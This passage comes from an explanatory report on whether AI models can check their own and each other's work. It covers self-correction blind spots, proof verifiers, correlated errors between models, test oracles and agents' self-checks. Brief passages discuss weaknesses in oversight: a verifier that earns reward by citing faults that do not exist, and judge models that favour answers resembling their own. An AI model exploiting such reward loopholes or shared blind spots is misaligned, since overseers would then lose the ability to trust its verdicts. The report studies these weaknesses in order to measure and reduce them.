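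Blocksworld is the exception, where self-critique raised accuracy from 40% to 55% and feedback naming the first error raised it to 87%, well above what fresh guesses achieved. On this task, GPT-4 judged its own plans tolerably well and could also use specific criticism.

### Finding a right answer and failing to choose it

Newer models still produce correct answers that they then fail to select. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain gave models 86 problems from AIME, an American school competition with whole-number answers. Each model produced eight solutions to a problem and then chose one. GPT-5.4-mini reached a correct answer at least once on 47 problems (54.7%) but selected a correct one on only 36 (41.9%).

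Self-selection still improved accuracy. Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of its "sampling headroom" and Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43%. If headroom means the difference between single-sample accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct sample, GPT-5.4-mini was right about 35% of the time with a single sample, and choosing among eight added about seven percentage points using only extra computation. Majority voting did not close the gap for these models.

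Jain found a larger gap in the stronger of two models and argues that the gap widens as models become better at generating answers, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Similar caution applies when another model makes the choice. On 86 problems, a stronger verifier gained 3.5 points and a weaker one lost 2.3, a difference of only three more correct choices and two fewer, respectively.

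### Errors that a model corrects only in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the knowledge to do so, or because it has the knowledge and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by presenting the same error in two places. In one condition, the error, such as a claim that 1 + 1 = 3, appeared in the user's message. In the other, the same words appeared at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. If the model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own response, it can't be failing for lack of knowledge.

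Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than the user's. If it reaches the right answer in 80% of cases with the user's errors and 28% with its own, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning was 64.5%, which does not mean that they failed to correct 64.5% of their errors.

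Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-14B went from 12% accuracy to 87%, slightly above the 84% it reached with reasoning on. The word adds no information about the problem, but it makes the model more likely to reconsider and do the computation it had skipped. However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so these results do not measure how often "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a correct answer.

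Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words that mark a change of mind, such as "wait" or "however". The typical example in two collections of text from reasoning models has 30 to 170 of them. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. The model improved on mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so it probably learned to recheck its work rather than learning new mathematics. Models already trained for reasoning have little or no blind spot on this test.

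Most of these errors were planted in the model's text. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models certainly had the knowledge to catch the errors they caught. They could have missed the rest because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it. The test also cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears, because the user's error always comes in an earlier turn.

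A related bias appears when models judge finished answers. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested six verifiers only on wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each verifier accepted its own wrong answers more often than those of other models, even after adjustment for its overall leniency. This could happen because a model has the same blind spots when answering and verifying, or because it prefers answers written in its own style.

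### When checking is easier than solving

A second look should help on some tasks because checking a solution takes much less work than finding one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, an essay on training AI, gives the example of sudoku, where a solver may try many numbers in a square but a checker only has to confirm that the finished grid follows the rules. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, however, takes about as much work as computing it. Checking can even be harder than proposing a solution. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but finding out whether it improves health would take years.

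A check that is easy for a program can be hard for a language model. Checking a graph colouring takes only one comparison per link, yet GPT-4 rejected nearly all the correct colourings. Stechly and colleagues doubt that the usual argument from computational complexity applies to language models at all. If a model answers by roughly recalling similar text, the number of steps in the ideal procedure may have little to do with how well it performs. The argument is stronger for models that do carry out the steps, and writing out their reasoning can help them do so.

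*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) divides self-correction into detecting that an answer is wrong, finding the first faulty step, and replacing it. In the paper's method, Thought-ICS, a model writes one complete step at a time. When a check rejects the answer, the model names the first step that does not follow from the problem and the earlier steps. The system deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The researchers compared this with the same procedure on continuous text, where the model had to quote the faulty passage instead of naming a step.

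The first test of Thought-ICS used an answer key to identify which answers needed correction, and covered eight models and six sets of questions. In this test, Thought-ICS produced a "self-correction lift" of 15–31%. Depending on the model, 36–90% of its attempts to find the error left only sound steps in place, compared with 17–67% for continuous text. Restarting from sound steps was on average 2.7 times as likely to give a correct answer as restarting from a point after the first error. Three Claude models provided the reference location of the first error, so these figures measure agreement with other models.

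The answer key explains part of the improvement, because with it the model retries only wrong answers and leaves every correct one unchanged. It cannot explain why separate, numbered steps worked better than continuous text, since both methods used the same key. That advantage comes from the change in how the model's context presents its reasoning.

Without the answer key, the models had to detect their own errors. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of correct ones. The basic version of Thought-ICS ultimately corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and spoiled 3.9% of the initially correct ones. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 700 correct, it would correct about 32 and spoil about 27. The models were worse at recognizing correct answers in later rounds, partly because the easily recognized ones had already left the loop.

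Changing the context of the check helped a little. In one version, the model wrote questions about the facts and calculations in its answer, then answered them without seeing that answer. This raised the share of errors it flagged from 55% to 59%, with no increase in false alarms. Passing the model's explanation of the error on to the next attempt nearly doubled the improvement for the GPT-OSS models but did little for smaller models. For models with at least 14 billion parameters, the combined method matched or beat Self-Refine and another method that rewrites the whole response. Samanta and colleagues still regard error detection as the bottleneck.

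### Provers that check their own proofs

The most impressive examples of models checking their own work come from mathematical proofs. Proofs written in ordinary language are hard to grade automatically, because they often have no final answer to compare with a key, and when they do, faulty reasoning can still lead to the correct answer.

DeepSeekMath-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, started from a familiar weakness. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that when a model had to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to declare the proof correct even if a separate verifier could easily find flaws. They therefore trained a verifier first. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor gaps, and 0 for fatally flawed. The verifier read the problem and the proof, listed any faults and predicted the score, and its reward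 was

1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score but justifying it with a fault that does not exist. To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and the researchers trained a second model, a "meta-verifier", to judge whether the reported faults were real. They then added its judgments to the verifier's reward.

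Next they trained a model to write proofs and assess them. Proof quality made up 76% of the main reward, and the accuracy of the self-assessment made up 24%. The model could therefore get a higher reward for a flawed proof by reporting the flaw than by calling the proof perfect.

As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find, so the researchers automated the scoring in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every fault the verifier reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of these faults, and full marks if it confirmed none. In spot checks, the automated scores agreed well with expert judgment.

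The finished model worked on difficult problems with no outside help. It first wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then used the criticisms to revise the best proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 reviews. Human experts judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. These grades are stronger evidence than the paper's results on step-by-step refinement, because DeepSeek's own verifier judged those.

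This success came from both training labels and extra computation. The mathematicians' scores came from outside the generator, and training stored information from them in the model's weights. The model received no new outside information while working on the contest problems, but it had enough computation to apply its trained ability to find faults thousands of times.

More computation can also improve grading without further training. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to a US olympiad and asked 20 models to grade them. No model agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with one another. The researchers then had a model argue for each possible grade from 0 to 7 and judge its own arguments, returning more often to the grades that looked promising or uncertain. This method beat the best earlier one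 by 26.4% on a standard measure of agreement with the experts.

In 2026 an NVIDIA system followed DeepSeek's approach at the IMO, with no proof checker, tools or internet access. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used a general model called Nemotron 3 Ultra and two specialists trained from it. One specialist learned from 414,890 examples of a DeepSeek model writing, reviewing and repairing proofs. The other was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good proofs. During the search, each specialist reviewed every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews gave it full marks.

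The researchers later tested several acceptance rules on 300 difficult proofs, using a jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as the standard. The likelihood ratios in the last column follow from the rules' error rates.

| Reviewers | Full marks required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
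| Reinforcement specialist | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Example-trained specialist | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.8 |
| Both specialists | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
| Both specialists | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |

The strict rule rejected four out of five correct proofs, a rate that would have made GPT-4's loop unworkable. The NVIDIA system could tolerate it because rejected proofs stayed in the pool, where the system could revise them or submit one if it found nothing better. Accepting a wrong proof did more harm because it ended the search on that problem.

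The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold, and used about 4,800 hours of GPU time. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores that year, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that steers existing models through long tasks. On the same contest, it raised GLM 5.2's score from 20.7 points in its maker's own coding agent to 32.0, and the model received no grades while it worked. Coding agents can usually run programs, so this gain may not come from rereading alone.

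Some errors got past all of NVIDIA's own reviews. In the test on 300 proofs, the strict rule accepted one that rested on an invalid symmetry argument, although a counterexample refutes its conclusion. All three Nemotron models gave it full marks in all 24 of their reviews, while the outside jury gave it zero. The jury was less helpful at the IMO itself. The system's own reviews and the jury's later grading both scored its six solutions at about 32 points. The official graders awarded 30, and the whole difference came from two problems whose solutions earned one point each. Moshkov and colleagues suspect a blind spot common to all these models, including those from other companies.

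## Does a fresh session or a different model supply new evidence?

Reviewing work with a second model can involve three separate changes: removing the generator's conversation, using a different model, and using a stronger one. Developers often make all three at once, for example by pasting one model's code into a new session with a more capable model from another company. Even reviewers from other companies overrated NVIDIA's olympiad solutions.

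### What each change could add

A fresh session gives the reviewer less text to read, so it can't supply a fact that the generator lacked. It may still reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay with an earlier conclusion. For example, if the payroll agent remarked earlier that a pay period excludes its last day, a reviewer that reads this remark may accept the short loop, while one that sees only the request and the code has to count the days itself. Tsui's experiment gives some reason to expect a benefit, because models corrected an error more readily when it was in a user's message than when it was in their own response. But a fresh session may leave out useful information, such as a requirement that the user added halfway through the conversation.

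A different model may have learned facts that the generator didn't, for example, that a recent release of the date library stopped accepting the argument that crashes the payroll function. It still couldn't determine which release the payroll server runs.

A stronger model may make better use of the same material, but it has usually also learned more facts, so replacing a reviewer with a stronger one tends to change both knowledge and reasoning.

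### Song's comparison of ten kinds of review

Song tested these changes on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6: ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. Claude then planted five errors of different types in each piece, 150 in total. Song had each piece reviewed three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. The outside reviewers were GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash.

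In the table, precision is the share of reported faults that matched a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

| Reviewer | What it read | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and work | 32.3 | 28.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0 | 29.2 | 29.3 |
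| Claude, fresh session | Work only | 28.6 | 31.5 | 27.1 |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1 | 26.2 | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and work | 26.8 | 30.6 | 24.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and work | 24.0 | 35.1 | 20.0 |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Request and work | 23.8 | 27.4 | 21.8 |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7 | 21.0 | 22.7 |

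Fresh-session review scored slightly higher than same-session review, at 28.6% against 27.1%, and the best outside reviewer scored 32.3%. Neither difference from fresh-session review was statistically significant. Only the second review in the same session differed significantly, and it did worse. With only 30 pieces of work, the experiment could easily have missed real differences. Fresh-session review scored 37.2% in its first run and 23.7% in its third, a wider range than the whole table covers.

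Removing the conversation didn't clearly change which errors Claude found, either. On average, two fresh-session reviews shared 52% of their combined findings. A fresh-session review and a same-session review shared 60%. The overlap was lower between a fresh-session Claude review and a review by another model, at 46% for GPT-5.4 and 37% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Combining the two models' reviews caught more errors because each model found some that the other missed. In the first run, a fresh-session Claude review found 56 of the 150 errors and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two fresh-session Claude reviews together found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.7 to 22 points.

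The two models' chances of finding an error were still not independent. If they had been, both models would have found about 24 of the same errors, and together they would have found about 96 different errors. Adding a Gemini 2.5 Pro review raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

### Was the second model different or just stronger?

Much of the 14-point gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a more capable reviewer, rather than from its being a different model. In the first run, GPT-5.4 alone found as many errors as two Claude reviews combined. Song also compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 pieces of work for which every session succeeded. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that was not significant.

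Song lists several other confounds. Each level of capability had only one model, and a single model generated all the work. Fresh-session and same-session review differed in access to the original request as well as to the rest of the conversation. GPT-5.4 ran inside a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. The pairs used the same number of review calls but not necessarily the same amount of computation.

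The Claude reviews came from Song's earlier experiments, and none of their raw output survives. Song excluded one run of 30 same-session reviews because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the data files. Song also excluded 14 failed calls to outside models. If that run is restored and the failed calls are scored as empty reviews, same-session review drops to 24.5% and GPT-5.4 with the request drops to 30.9%. The second review in the same session is still the only condition that differs significantly from fresh-session review.

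An automatic matcher matched findings to planted errors by line number and keyword. It could count a finding as correct when it pointed to the right line for the wrong reason, and it counted any real but unplanted error as a false alarm. It compared the findings with Korean descriptions, but 20 of the 30 fresh-session Claude reviews in the first run were in English. The language mismatch may have lowered Claude's score and exaggerated the benefit of adding GPT-5.4.

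The results also depended on the kind of work. On code, Claude in a fresh session scored 40.7% and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2%, but on tutorials, all six outside conditions beat all four Claude conditions. Song also repeated the pairing analysis on error-detection data from 2024. In that data, the mixed pair found only 0.5 percentage points more errors than two reviews by the model that had generated the work, a difference that could easily be chance.

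### Verifier gain

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more models, 37 in total, on nine benchmarks that range from Sudoku to general knowledge. They considered a system that draws answers from a solver until a verifier accepts one. If the system can keep drawing, the accuracy of its final answers approaches the verifier's precision, which here means the share of accepted answers that are correct. They therefore define

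verifier gain = verifier's precision − solver's accuracy

By this measure, the gain is 3.5 percentage points for the critic in the earlier worked example and about 26 for the test. A verifier whose acceptances have a likelihood ratio of 1 has no gain. Lu and colleagues checked the measure on 144 pairs of solvers and verifiers with up to ten draws per problem, and it predicted the actual improvement well.

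Gains from verification were smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked answers from different families. A model that was better at solving problems was usually a more accurate verifier, but it was also more likely to accept wrong answers if they came from itself or its own family.

Strong reasoning models may gain little from verifying their own solutions because they already check their work while solving the problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Training for reasoning reduced the gain from self-verification in the two Qwen families and increased the gain from verifying other families' work.

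The researchers also measured how similar two models' solutions were, using a program that represents each text's meaning as a list of numbers. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own, and the gain was lower for those pairs.

These comparisons don't fully separate the effect of model family from the effect of solver strength. A strong model that checks its own answers is checking a strong solver, while many of the solvers it checks from other families are weaker, and their answers leave more room for improvement. Similarity between models is also confounded with strength, since two strong models will often resemble each other by both being right.

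### Errors from stronger generators

Weaker generators also make errors that are easier to detect, as Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification*. They used 15 models as both generators and verifiers on mathematics, knowledge and language reasoning. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution, the likelihood ratio of its acceptances would fall from 3.1 for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.2 for Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain the drop, since the comparison included only problems that every generator sometimes got wrong.

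In the examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, weak generators often contradicted themselves. A strong generator was more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. A critic that looks for contradictions would catch the first kind of error but miss the second.

A stronger verifier did not always solve this problem when Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's advantage was greatest when checking weak or medium generators' solutions to problems of medium difficulty. With a strong generator, or on the hardest problems, the two verifiers produced similar and mostly small gains. On the hardest problems, a verifier may try to solve the problem itself, get it wrong, and reject a correct solution that disagrees with its own. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B were general models prompted to verify, without the specialized training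 DeepSeek gave its proof verifier.

### How often models make the same mistake

If two models tend to choose the same wrong answer, the second model's agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is correct. Kim, Garg and colleagues measured this tendency in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

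The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often one model gets a question wrong when the other does. It also comes from multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard. Some agreement is expected because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. If the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will also agree on an answer that the key marks wrong.

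An example shows how much these overlaps matter. Suppose two models each correctly answer 80% of a set of four-option questions, and a user treats the second model's agreement as support for the first model's answer.

| How the models' errors overlap | Likelihood ratio of agreement |
|---|---|
| They err on unrelated questions and choose among wrong options at random | 12 |
| They err on unrelated questions but choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err | 6.7 |
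| The second model also errs on 60% of the questions that the first gets wrong, and they then choose the same wrong option 60% of the time | 2.5 |

The second model has the same accuracy in every row, so accuracy alone can't tell a user how much its agreement is worth.

Kim and colleagues found that models agreed on errors more often when they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. Models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

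Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found a related effect when models marked written answers without an answer key. Nine judge models gave higher marks to models whose multiple-choice answers resembled their own, even after adjustment for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. A more capable reviewer may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them with a capable generator.

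### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a system runs all the versions and uses the majority output. Voting works best if the versions fail on different inputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

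Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six versions never failed, and all 27 succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the versions failed independently. For example, more than one student considered only one of the two ways three points can form a straight line.

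The students had been told not to discuss the project, so they probably did not make the same mistakes by anchoring on each other's work. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Susan Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent shared faults.

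*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs from five coding-agent systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such tests. Several agents made the same mistake in all three programming languages. They used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

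Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. It removed errors that only one program in a group made, but not errors that two of the three shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that voting would have produced if the programs had failed independently, while groups from a single model achieved 27%. Changing the prompt made little difference.

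### When a second model is a new source

A second model supplies new evidence if it contributes a relevant fact that the generator lacked. If it only draws conclusions from facts the generator also had, it provides a second reading of the same evidence, as a fresh session with the same model always does.

Lu and colleagues' results suggest that most of the benefit they measured came from a second reading of the problem. Gains were larger on mathematics, logic and Sudoku, where the problem contains most of what a verifier needs, than on factual questions. If a verifier from another model family helped mainly by knowing different facts, gains should have been largest on factual questions. Checking a factual answer takes about the same knowledge as giving it, and the verifier often lacked that knowledge too.

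Song's small test on news articles is a more likely case of different knowledge. Each model reviewed each of 12 articles three times. GPT-5.4 found 77% of the 43 known errors, and Claude in a fresh session found 56%. Together they found 86%, so Claude found some errors that GPT-5.4 had missed. But the combined figure pools six reviews of each article, and three more reviews by GPT-5.4 could also have raised the total.

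A new source is easier to recognize when the reviewer states the fact behind its verdict. For example, someone can look up the claim "This argument was removed in the latest release." A comment like "The date handling seems fragile" could come from the code alone, and having another model reword it adds little.

The same differences in knowledge can make a reviewer reject correct work. In Song's experiment, a keyword search attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to gaps or biases in what the reviewer had learned. In 136 of these, the reviewer objected that a feature or tool did not exist. Running the tool or reading its documentation can settle such a dispute, while another model's opinion may not.

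## What does running or inspecting the work add?

When a reviewer claims that a feature does not exist, someone can run the code to check. The outcome is an observation that neither the generator nor the reviewer had before. But a program's output shows only what the program does. Any judgment about whether the program does what the user wanted depends on the test or specification used to check it.

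### What each executable check observes

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to add a 5% late fee to invoices that are more than 30 days overdue. The agent misreads the rule and writes code that adds the fee from day 30. An invoice for €200 that is exactly 30 days overdue should incur no fee, but the code charges €10.

A compiler translates source code into a form the computer can run, and checks that the code is grammatical, that every name is defined and, in many languages, that the types of values are compatible. It would reject code that multiplies a customer's name by 0.05. But it accepts the agent's mistake, because it never processes an invoice and "at least 30" is as valid a comparison as "more than 30".

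A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected value. For the 30-day invoice, the code returns €10. The test fails if its author expected €0 and passes if they expected €10. A test on a 45-day invoice would pass under either reading of the rule, because both give the same fee. Compilers and tests also depend on the software installed where they run, so they can reveal facts about the machine, like the outdated argument that crashed the payroll function.

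Agents often edit workbooks through a library that writes formulas into cells without calculating them, so the agents never see the results. A recalculation engine opens the file, calculates every formula and stores the values. This can expose cell errors and formulas that behave unexpectedly. For example, spreadsheet programs generally rank text above any number, so if the days overdue are stored as text, a formula that checks them against a 30-day limit will charge a late fee on an invoice that is only 12 days late. The recalculated values make this visible, but they don't show whether the fee should start on day 30 or day 31.

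A proof checker takes a theorem and a proof, both in a formal language, and checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic. A proof about the late-fee code can cover every possible invoice, whereas a test covers only the invoices someone tried. But if the theorem states that every invoice at least 30 days overdue incurs the fee, the checker will accept a valid proof of it whether or not that is the intended rule.

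### Where a test's expected answer comes from

Software engineers call the source of a test's expected answer the test oracle. It can be a person who knows the rule, an older program that people trust, or the written request. Some checks need no expected answer for each input, such as checking that a program doesn't crash or that compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original. These checks are useful and take little effort, but they can't show when a late fee should start.

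An agent that writes both the code and the tests usually takes the expected answers from its own reading of the request. If it believes that the fee starts on day 30, it will write code that returns €10 and a test that checks for €10. The test can still catch mistakes in implementing that reading, such as a misplaced decimal point. But a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence that the reading is correct, because the test would pass whether or not the agent had understood the rule.

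*VerifierBench* shows how this happens. Agents had to write a program that accepts every valid solution to a task and rejects invalid ones. The program was the work to be checked, and the agents could test it only by writing sample solutions and seeing whether it gave the intended verdicts. In a task based on Django, a framework for building websites, one agent's program wrongly rejected solutions that changed a certain kind of file. The agent repaired its program until every test gave the intended result, but none of its sample solutions changed such a file, so more tests of the same sort would also have passed.

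The researchers traced 16 faulty programs in this way. For eight of them, the agent had tried only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. For the other eight, none of the agent's own tests had confirmed that a correct solution would pass. In one shopping task, the program used a keyword list to identify office items, but the list omitted headphones, and the program rejected all nine valid solutions. The researchers selected these 16 cases to explain known failures, so they don't show how common each cause is.

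The researchers also ran the agents' programs on 4,993 hidden cases. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21% to 70% of valid solutions and rejected 79% to 96% of invalid ones. In the records they analysed, about nine in ten wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every case for their task. A rejection from such a program is not evidence that a solution is invalid, however much code the program runs. Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by about one point or less, on a scale where perfect agreement is 100. In one set-up, it used up its allowance of test runs on 77 of 127 tasks at high effort, compared with 4 at low effort.

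People who write tests for someone else's code can also misread the task. *Veritas* recounts how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests attached. They flagged 61% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions. Researchers later found 26 tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions, even in the set of 500 that survived this screening. The code and the tests are less likely to share a mistake when a separate author writes the tests, especially if the generator cannot see them, but the expected answers are only as good as that author's understanding of the task.

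### How much agents' own checks reveal

Nearly all agents that work in a command line test their work as they go. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how informative these tests are. They ran ten agents three times each on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Language models read each run and marked when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh environment and graded the solution with the benchmark's official tests, to compare that grade with the result of the agent's own check.

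| Average across ten agents | Share |
|---|---|
| Agent checked its first complete solution | 99.5% |
| Check exposed an error, when the solution was wrong | 61.4% |
| Check found no error, when the solution was right | 90.3% |
| Solution was wrong, when the check exposed an error | 92.7% |
| Solution was right, when the check found no error | 51.5% |
| Agent repaired an error that it had detected | 49.4% |

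From these rates, a clean check has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. That is weak for a verifier that can run anything, though better than the rereading critic in the earlier worked example. The 51.5% figure also reflects a low starting point, since the averages imply that only about a third of first solutions were right. If 70% had been right, a clean check would have raised the probability that a solution was right to roughly 85%.

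The agents still improved after their first complete solution, raising their accuracy by an average of 25.4 percentage points, with a range from 14.6 to 36.5. Errors that a check exposed were usually real, and agents given a concrete failure could fix it about half the time.

Luo and colleagues then changed how well an agent checks without changing what it can run. They let three smaller Qwen models each produce a solution, had a stronger model take over to check and repair it, and trained the smaller models on the successful continuations. The smaller models' success rates rose by 9.7 to 16.9 points. Training on complete runs by the stronger model helped less, by 4.5 to 8.6 points. More of the improvement came from what the models did after their first solutions (7.2 points on average) than from better first solutions (5.5 points), so before training the models weren't using the access they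 had well.

### Proof checkers and misstated theorems

A proof checker avoids some of these problems because nobody has to choose test inputs, and its results can be extremely reliable. For example, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning the predicted speed becomes infinite at some points. OpenAI had the proof certified in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Scientific American wrote that this "all but guarantees its correctness".

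The guarantee covers the proof of the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists what this guarantee leaves out. A file can introduce an extra axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it. It can use the placeholder "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean then accepts everything that depends on it. It can also hand part of the checking to a compiler, which increases how much software readers have to trust. Readers can look for these shortcuts mechanically, and a single command lists the axioms a theorem depends on.

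A mistranslated theorem is harder to detect, because someone has to compare the formal statement with the conjecture it is supposed to express. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove that every prime number greater than 2 is odd, but types "less than 2" by mistake. No prime is less than 2, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. Lean would also accept a proof that every prime less than 2 is even. Both proofs are valid, and Lean can't detect the mistake because it has access only to the file, not to what the mathematician meant to prove.

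### Giving a code reviewer the repository

Most software comes without a formal specification, so a reviewer has to infer what a change should do from the code around it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI built an automated reviewer for this job. Most earlier systems gave the model only the diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), perhaps with a little surrounding text. A diff might show, for example, that a function now returns an amount in cents, but not that another file still expects euros.

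People rated the comments that several reviewers made on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from reading other files and how much from running code.

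Training had a further effect. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI trained specifically to review code, made comments that were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant. The aim of this training was to make the reviewer worth listening to, even at the cost of missing some problems. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

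Suppose a correct comment saves a developer an hour, every comment takes ten minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with a 60% chance of being correct then saves 24 minutes on average. One with a 15% chance wastes about five minutes on average, and a developer who receives many of these will probably stop reading them.

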